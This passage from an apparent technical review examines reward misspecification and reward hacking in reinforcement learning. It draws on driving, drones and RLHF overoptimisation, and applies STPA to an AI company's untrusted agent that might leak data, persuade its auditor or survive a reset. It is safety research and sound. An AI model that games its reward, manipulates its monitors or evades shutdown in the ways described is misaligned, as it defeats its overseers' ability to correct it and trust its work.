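PDMS fails the risk check, however. Driving scores higher on average than standing still until about five scenes in twelve end in a crash. Multiplying by zero works like a constraint when a path is certain to lead to a collision, but training averages over uncertain outcomes, and a crash can lower the score by at most 100 points. Suppose one path makes 90% of the possible progress with no risk, and another makes 95% with a 1% chance of a crash. If everything else is perfect, the safe path scores 95.8 and the risky one averages 96.9, even though it gains only about two metres at 36 km/h.

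In practice, these systems start from policies trained on human driving, and training usually penalises large departures from those policies. The imitation and the penalty may make the trained car much more cautious than its reward requires.

Fu and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning affected extended comfort, which PDMS omits but a newer version of the score includes. Extended comfort measures whether a car's successive plans agree with each other. It fell from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 in two versions of one planner, and from 63.7 to 19.7 in another planner. PDMS rose in all three cases, while the newer score fell by about 4 to 6 points. In a fourth case, extended comfort fell by less than 2 points, so the damage isn't inevitable.

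Adding the attribute to the reward seems to help. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a planner trained on different parts of the newer score. With only the safety terms, the planner avoided collisions well but made poor progress, and scored 72.0 overall. Adding progress raised this to 82.4, and adding comfort, including extended comfort, raised it to 85.3. The developers used the same score for training and the final comparison, so an attribute that the newer score also omits would not affect the result.

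Some recent work still uses reward shaping. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) rewards simulated cars for staying near the centre of the road and for moving at 2.5 m/s or more. The weights on most terms vary at random during training, and the policy receives them as inputs, so it learns many driving styles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that designers using this method must choose the ranges for the weights instead of the weights themselves. It also compares a simple reward with a shaped one. Both produced cars that rarely crashed among copies of themselves but failed to adapt to traffic that followed a different driving model. Changing the reward alone would probably not have fixed this, because training did not include the other traffic.

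*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small highway study, adjusted its reward by trial and error. A large speed reward made the agent accelerate until it crashed. With a smaller one, the agent survived longer but got stuck changing lanes endlessly, so the researchers added a reward for staying in the rightmost lane. *CARE-Drive* (2026) made a finer adjustment by adding an extra progress term to PDMS, and the best weight tested improved the result by 0.1 points. For comparison, Fu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved other planners' scores by 0.12 to 0.18.

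Developers now look for loopholes more openly. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model scored well on speed by making most of its cars stall. Its developers caught this by also counting stalled cars and comparing speeds with recorded traffic.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to reviewing the written reward. The benchmark compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people, only at 3 and 5 seconds, and scores it on the best match. The developers saw that a policy could wander between those two moments, or learn to copy whichever rated path was easiest. For training, they therefore checked the path at every second from 1 to 5 and combined the comparisons using weights that the policy could not influence. They still used the original score to report results.

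## The same flawed reward under stronger optimisation

Knox and colleagues' checks apply to a reward as its designers wrote it. But the same flawed reward can be harmless with a weak agent and harmful with a stronger one on the same road. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents of different ability on the same flawed rewards.

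### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the others, the agent sets social distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward for what the designers want and a flawed proxy reward for training. They then made the agent's network 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation.

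| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
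| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the ramp, where average speed seems a reasonable proxy for short commutes. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 15 m/s and the others slow from 25 to 22 m/s, the average speed is 21.7 m/s. If it stops on the ramp and never merges, the average is 23.8 m/s, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. Over one kilometre, merging gives an average travel time of 46 seconds. If the car stops, the average reaches 67 seconds after it has waited ten minutes, and continues to rise.

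Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp instead. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden shift a phase transition. An engineer who tested only the small networks would have had no reason to doubt the reward.

They also varied the agent's ability in three other ways. More precise control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training in Riverraid first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. The proxy in that case gave too little weight to smooth movement, a flaw that had seemed harmless when only the network's size changed.

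Some of these results count as failures only because of what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks made the patient safer but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Many patients would not call that a failure, although the stopped car is harder to defend.

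Because a phase transition gives little warning, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy with a trusted one that people have checked, and flag it if the two would often act differently in the same situation. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Three detectors achieved between 45% and 89% on five tasks, and each fell below 60% on at least one. For the proxy that led to the stopped car, two of the three reached only 53% and 55%. These figures are rough because each task included only 10 to 23 policies.

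### Why a good proxy stops working

Average speed is a good measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour does not reveal that average speed is a bad proxy when a car does.

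Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations and in RLHF. They reversed the insulin task, so the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises saving money. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
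| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

The penalty keeps the new policy close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it can prevent hacking, using this bound:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

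Each Δ*J* is the new policy's improvement over the base policy on one of the two rewards, and each σ is the spread of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is *r*. χ² measures how much the new policy changes the time spent in each situation, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends far more time in a situation that was rare under the base policy.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. If the new policy spends 2% of its time there, the square root is only 0.06, so almost any gain in the proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward. If it spends 50% there, the square root is about 3, and the proxy must improve by three standard deviations before the bound guarantees anything.

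The usual RLHF penalty compares a policy's actions with those of the base policy, which may not be enough when actions have lasting effects. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations the policies reach worked better in all three simulations. However, the results in the table are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

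### How far a reward model can guide training

In RLHF, the proxy is a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises this proxy too strongly. Human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

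They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative is reinforcement learning. For both, they used a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that also appears in the RLHF penalty, to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

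$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

*R* is the gold score relative to the starting policy. The coefficient α represents the gain from optimisation, and β represents the loss as the policy moves into territory where the proxy is unreliable. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

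$$d^{*}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling. The gold score peaks with a gain of 1 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 at *d* = 3 and to zero at *d* = 4, although the proxy score is still rising. A more accurate proxy has a smaller β, which moves the peak to a larger *d*. In reinforcement learning, if α/β is 2, halving β moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to about 20.

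Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far, while Pan and colleagues compared them after training. A more capable agent could therefore do more damage by moving further, even if it does no more damage at each distance. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence against an effect of size.

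Their gold model also cannot reveal errors people make when judging answers. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on their RLHF "true" reward because they found it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

### What newer work has revised

The basic pattern has persisted across alignment methods and model sizes, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on an exploitable reward can leave a model worse at its task than it was before training.

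Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now provide one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

Increasing the divergence beyond about ln *M* therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles ln *M*, so 500 times as much data allows about twice the divergence and raises the possible gain by only 40%.

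Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores, and about 95% when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They used best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing with human preferences and actual policy training.

Recent results complicate the link between ability and reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found smaller reward-hacking gaps in stronger models, though even the strongest had one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during ordinary reinforcement learning. After earlier fine-tuning had primed them, most of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to do so within 100 steps, but one of that size never did. General ability can help a model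 do the task properly, so it is a poor measure of how strongly training optimises a flawed reward.

### Why almost every proxy can fail

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

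Their theorem concerns sets of policies that fill a region of policy space, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

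*F* counts how often policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. These counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. For each reward function, total reward rises fastest in one direction. If the two reward functions have different directions, a small step can always raise one total and lower the other. Because the points fill a region, some policy lies at the end of that step.

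Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, there are eight policies, and the two rewards never rank a pair of them in opposite orders. That changes if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, which makes it hackable.

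Restricting the policies to a finite set therefore helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The designer still has to find such a proxy. With the robot's eight policies, for example, a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

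The proxy remains hackable even if the set is restricted to policies that score well on it or stay within a limit on KL divergence, because the remaining policies still fill a region. A KL limit can still reduce how much true reward is lost during training.

The two policies in the theorem are possible, but training may never find them. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to reach. Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with this caution, since four of their nine flawed proxies did no harm as networks grew.

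### Triggers that training makes more common

A triggering condition is part of the driving scenario. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* gives the example of a cruise control whose narrow radar view matters only when a slower vehicle is ahead on a bend. The radar does not affect how many bends the road has.

The optimiser's strength is not part of a scenario, so it is not a triggering condition. On the ramp, the triggering condition is a car that needs to merge into traffic, and small and large networks both encounter it. Stronger optimisation changes how the policy responds. An engineer can account for this by analysing every trained policy as a new system.

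But a policy can also affect how often a triggering condition occurs. Suppose entering some condition earns Δ more reward than avoiding it. Before training, the policy enters it with probability *p*. Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy enters it with probability *p*′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

This follows from the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Aouad and colleagues use. It applies to one-step problems, such as choosing a whole answer to a prompt. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and Δ is 1 point, the result depends strongly on the penalty.

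| Penalty weight τ | Odds multiply by | Probability of entering the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |

Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the condition from an uncommon event into the usual one. A team that had tested the policy at 0.2 might well regard it as a minor problem. If the condition had lowered the reward, the same formula would have made it rarer, so whether training makes a trigger more or less common depends on how the trigger affects the reward.

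Data from ordinary traffic are therefore not enough to estimate *P*(*T*), the first probability in Putze and colleagues' sum. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* describes a Mercedes-Benz project that uses data from production cars to estimate how often scenarios occur. Such data are well suited to estimating how often fog occurs or another car cuts in. But they reflect how today's drivers and cars behave, so they would contain almost no examples of a car waiting on a ramp forever. Engineers need to measure how often triggers occur while the learned policy is in control.

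### Repeating the analysis after training

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 provides for a new risk evaluation if assumptions about the environment or traffic rules change. Engineers could also treat further training as a modification and repeat the analysis each time. This seems largely sufficient for a policy that stops learning at release. Such a policy enters triggering conditions at a stable rate as long as its surroundings are stable, so engineers can test it like any other design.

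In iterated RLHF, developers also improve the reward itself. They collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds should add β*d* ln *k* to the gold score, assuming their coefficients stay constant. By this formula, going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, while going from three to four adds only 0.29β*d*.

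Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar decline in practice. Over-optimisation shrank over four rounds, but gains faded after the third and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method, while a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to recover. Repeating the analysis may therefore require discarding a trained policy rather than modifying it.

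Timing is a harder problem. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks, averaging about 230 updates each. Nobody could repeat nine clauses of analysis after every update. The onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit a loophole, varied between runs with identical settings. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach it sooner. An analysis of the settings, or of one earlier run, is therefore not enough to approve the next policy.

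Deng and colleagues also provide the best evidence that analysis can predict hacking before it appears in training. Their simulator learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset of hacking in a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five actual runs with the target settings. They used the simulator to choose an order of training tasks that let training run 96.6% longer before hacking began. But the simulator learns from hacks that a detector can already recognise, so it helps with known hazardous scenarios and does little to find unknown ones. Closing known loopholes may not be enough either. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models switched to the remaining loopholes when some were blocked, apparently because they had learned to predict what the evaluator would accept.

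Developers can also limit the optimisation itself, much as Conrad and Schildbach limited their car's speed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to do so in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that pursue a fixed, flawed objective defined only by outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an agent that makes random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

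Finding the right amount of optimisation requires some measure of the true reward. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score start to fall because they had a gold model. Developers without one would need to collect new human judgements during training and stop when people begin to rate the outputs lower. They would probably stop too late if a phase transition happened between two checks.

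## System-theoretic hazard analysis of a learned drone policy

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method behind some of Conrad and Schildbach's triggering conditions, is used to find unsafe decisions rather than broken parts. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for conventional systems, whose designers know how each controller makes its decisions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated delivery drone.

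### From losses to loss scenarios

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 without any part failing. As the lander descended, its legs unfolded as planned and vibrated within their design limits. Sensors in the footpads sent a brief signal, which the computer registered as a touchdown. The computer then shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses the crash as a teaching example. The project's safety assessment had concentrated on failures and overlooked a missing software requirement.

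An STPA of the lander would start with the losses to prevent, such as the lander's destruction, and the hazards that could lead to them. Engineers would then draw the control structure, a diagram which shows the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a computer, a person or a team.

Next, engineers ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four cases: a controller can fail to give a needed command, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. On the lander, the unsafe control action was shutting down the engines in the air. Finally, engineers look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Thomas sorts these scenarios into four classes.

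| Where the problem lies | Example on the lander |
|---|---|
| Controller | The computer has a correct signal that the lander is in the air, but shuts down the engines |
| Feedback | Vibration produces a false touchdown signal |
| Control path | The engines receive a shutdown command that the computer did not give |
| Controlled process | The engines stop without receiving a command |

A wrong reward belongs in the first class because it can make a policy choose badly even when its information is correct. For this class, Thomas tells analysts to ask why the controller would make such a decision. He lists the controller's responsibilities, such as the end states it is supposed to bring about, among the possible answers. A learned policy gets those responsibilities mainly from the reward.

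### Using STPA to find triggering conditions

ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one way to find triggering conditions. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba et al., 2023) applies STPA to a design for a driverless car. The analysis starts with one hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop and swerving out of the lane.

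This gave them 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved remote drivers, and the other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They discarded 48 of these, mainly because they involved hardware or network faults, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the car's sensors.

Graubohm and colleagues point out that STPA does not identify the hazards it starts from. Engineers who forget a hazardous behaviour will also miss the unsafe control actions that could produce it. The team looked for triggering conditions only in the car's surroundings.

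They also saw no need to distinguish a flawed control algorithm from a flawed process model, which is the controller's picture of the world. The distinction is useful for a learned policy because a drone that misjudges its distance from a tree needs better perception, while one that judges the distance correctly and still flies too close may need a different reward.

### Testing a policy phase by phase

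In a conventional drone, separate modules handle perception, route planning and motor control, so engineers can examine the commands that pass between them. A neural policy turns sensor readings directly into actions, with no separate command for avoiding an obstacle and no process model that an engineer can read. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that examining every possible state and action instead would quickly become intractable.

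They therefore train the policy on the whole mission but test it on one phase at a time. They treat avoiding an obstacle as a single control action and apply the four types of unsafe action to it. For example, the drone may avoid a tree too late or not turn sharply enough.

To find loss scenarios, the analysts disturb the drone's sensors, actuators or surroundings in experiments and observe what happens. They use the results to set operating limits or to change the reward and training conditions. They then retrain the policy and repeat the analysis.

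Another option is to analyse everything except the policy. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, did this before test flights of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed military aircraft flown by agents trained with reinforcement learning. They assumed that the agent could do anything at any time and asked whether the safeguards around it could handle that. They found that software limited the size of each command but did not prevent unsafe combinations or growing oscillations. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. Better safeguards would help whatever the reward was, but this kind of analysis cannot show whether the reward is wrong.

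### The delivery drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues analyse a drone that carries a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 metres of its target. The losses they consider are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

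They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method allows for a wide range of disturbances.

| What they disturb | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to half the field of view blocked; delays of up to 5 frames |
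| Actuators | The same range of noise; delays of up to 5 steps |
| Environment | Wind of up to 40 mph (18 m/s); fog from none to maximum density; moving obstacles |

They report results only for wind and different arrangements of trees, and only for obstacle avoidance.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
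| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles do not vary in size, which amounts to a smaller operational design domain. But the evidence is thin, since each rate appears to come from only 20 flights. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% after 20 successes in 20 flights, and about 22% after 19.

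To make the drone cope with stronger wind, the researchers added 3 million training steps at each wind level. The paper omits the results, but *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a slide presentation by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reports that including wind in training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. Even with 20 flights in each test, the improvement is probably too large to be due to chance. Wind was the triggering condition, and the policy was inadequate because it had not been trained in wind. This part of the study therefore found a gap in the training conditions, not a misspecified reward.

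### A possible reward flaw in still air

The best evidence of a reward flaw comes from the flights with one tree and no wind. The drone got past the tree every time but came closer than 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not treat this as a loss scenario, although coming too close is the first hazard on their list. In response, however, they added a proximity penalty to the reward.

That repair suggests that the original reward had no such penalty or too weak a one. The paper does not print the reward, however, so training may instead have failed to produce the behaviour that the reward favoured. An earlier presentation of the study also lists the drone as maintaining the minimum separation in still air, which contradicts the paper. Neither reports whether the new penalty made the drone keep its distance. The study therefore probably revealed a flaw in the reward but did not confirm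 it.

This discovery came from measuring the drone's distance from the tree and comparing it with a requirement, not from the disturbances. Disturbances are useful for testing whether a policy still works in worse conditions, but a policy trained on a wrong reward may pursue the wrong aim equally well in all of them. For example, the CoastRunners boat would look robust if it circled its lagoon just as efficiently in fog.

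In RL-STPA, engineers therefore consider the reward mainly as something to repair after a test goes badly. The presentation describes a wider process in which they define reward and cost functions alongside the safety requirements before training, but it includes no procedure for checking that the functions agree with the requirements.

### Asking why the reward favours an action

Thomas's question could provide such a procedure. Engineers would take an unsafe control action, assume the drone's information is correct, and ask why the drone would treat the action as right. They could then compare the scores of the unsafe action and a safer alternative, as in Knox and colleagues' loophole check, but without needing a trained agent.

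Suppose the drone earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step. A route that passes 0.1 metres from a tree takes 50 steps, and a wider route takes 55. The close route scores 50 and the wide one 45, so the reward favours the unsafe route.

The engineers could then add a penalty. Senczyszyn and colleagues evaluate obstacle avoidance with this formula, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres:

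$$-5\times\frac{0.25-d}{0.25}$$

At 0.1 metres the penalty is 3 points per step. If the drone spends four steps at that distance, the close route loses 12 points and scores 38, so the wide route scores higher.

The new term needs the same scrutiny. The formula as printed has no cut-off at 0.25 metres, so it adds 15 points at 1 metre from a tree. If developers copied it into the reward unchanged, hovering there would earn 14 points per step after the time penalty. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever would earn a discounted total of 1,400 points, far more than arriving. Senczyszyn and colleagues use the formula only for evaluation and presumably apply it only inside the limit. Setting the term to zero beyond 0.25 metres would fix this.

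Engineers could also use the four types of unsafe control action to examine each part of a reward.

| Type | Question about the reward | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does any term count this harm? | No penalty for passing close to a tree |
| Unsafe when given | Where does the term encourage bad behaviour? | A penalty for closeness also applies to the landing pad, so the drone avoids landing |
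| Wrong time | Does the reward or penalty come too late? | Discounting makes a penalty for damage after landing negligible |
| Wrong duration | Can the agent keep collecting the points? | The drone earns points for as long as it hovers |

The first question overlaps with Knox and colleagues' check for missing attributes. The others are about particular situations, so they are more useful for finding triggering conditions. But the engineers must still think of the unsafe action and a safer alternative. With an RLHF reward model, they could compare the scores of two answers but would have no separate terms to examine.

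### An assurance argument for a wheeled vehicle

Bragg and Habli (2018) had already warned in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that the choice of rewards and costs is critical to safety.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed procedure, AMLAS-RL. It adapts a method for supervised learning and produces an assurance argument, a structured set of safety claims with evidence for each. The reward comes up in five of the procedure's six stages.

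| Stage | Treatment of the reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Engineers identify requirements that are hard to express in the reward or conflict with the goal |
| 3. Data and test plans | They plan to measure behaviour separately, because total reward reveals little about it |
| 4. Learning | They design the reward and record it in a log |
| 5. Verification | An independent team tests the policy, ideally in scenarios that could expose reward hacking |
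| 6. Deployment | Engineers record sequences of bad behaviour that may indicate reward hacking |

AMLAS-RL thus requires evidence about the policy's behaviour and a record of the reward, but no separate argument that the reward matches the requirements. The worked example shows why such an argument would help. A simulated vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. Its reward gives points for approaching the goal, and Imrie and colleagues intend to subtract 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

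Suppose one pair of missions spends 40 steps in unsafe zones on the first mission and none on the second, while another pair spends 20 on each. This reward deducts 4 points from each pair, although only the first pair includes a mission that breaks the 20-step limit. Engineers could notice in Stage 2, before any training, that the reward does not distinguish between the two pairs.

The printed formula also contains a sign error. It subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would add 10 points. The trained vehicle collided in only 5% to 8% of missions, so the software presumably uses the correct sign. A reviewer could find the error by comparing the formula with the sentence that introduces it. The formal safety properties need the same review, because they swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle.

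In independent testing, the vehicle failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. In 250 such missions, it reached the goal 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random missions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in those zones, though some of these missions may also have failed by exceeding 20 steps. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to Stage 3 to reconsider training and testing, but do not establish whether the reward contributed to the failures.

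### STPA inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a language-model agent that helps researchers inside an AI company. It writes code and runs experiments with confidential material, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. Other models check the agent's work, a human auditor inspects suspicious results, and a team of developers can shut the agent down. The scenario comes from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe.

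Mylius concentrated on the theft of confidential data and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

| Unsafe control action | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Developers delay a shutdown after an attempted leak | Commercial pressure; security staff who lack authority |
| A reset fails to clear the agent's memory | A software bug; no check that the reset worked |
| An auditor approves a malicious result | Persuasion by the agent; no second review |
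| The agent keeps information between tasks | File permissions that are too broad; checks that miss the pattern |

Several of these causes lie outside the model, so tests of the model alone would miss them. For example, no capability test would reveal that security staff lack the authority to order a shutdown. According to Mylius, the analysis brought out several factors that the safety case should address. This is only weak evidence that STPA finds more than unstructured analysis, because the safety-case sketch was not meant to be complete and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

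A general-purpose agent's tasks have no fixed sequence or well-defined operating domain, so they would be hard to divide into phases like those of the drone's mission. Mylius instead analyses the commands and feedback that pass between the agent, its monitors and the company's staff, which stay much the same from task to task.

The analysis covers only deployment, so it leaves out the reward that trained the agent. But it does identify a similar problem among developers, who have a reason to delay a shutdown if their company judges them by research progress. An agent has a similar incentive when its reward counts progress but omits leaks.

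Mylius acknowledges that critics may find STPA subjective, slow and expensive, and that AI companies may lack people who know the method. The study also started from an existing threat model and did not examine a real company's system. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat using information from the developers. In a comparable trial at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if caught early, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents.

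Language models could reduce the effort by doing part of the analysis, but they introduce their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a model call that the tool never logged and a report that it emailed before anyone had resolved the validation errors.

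## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Mylius imagined an AI company whose security staff lacked the authority to order a shutdown. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, even though testers had noticed that the new version felt wrong. The update made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so the episode is unusually good evidence of how an RLHF reward can fail in a widely used product.

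### From release to withdrawal

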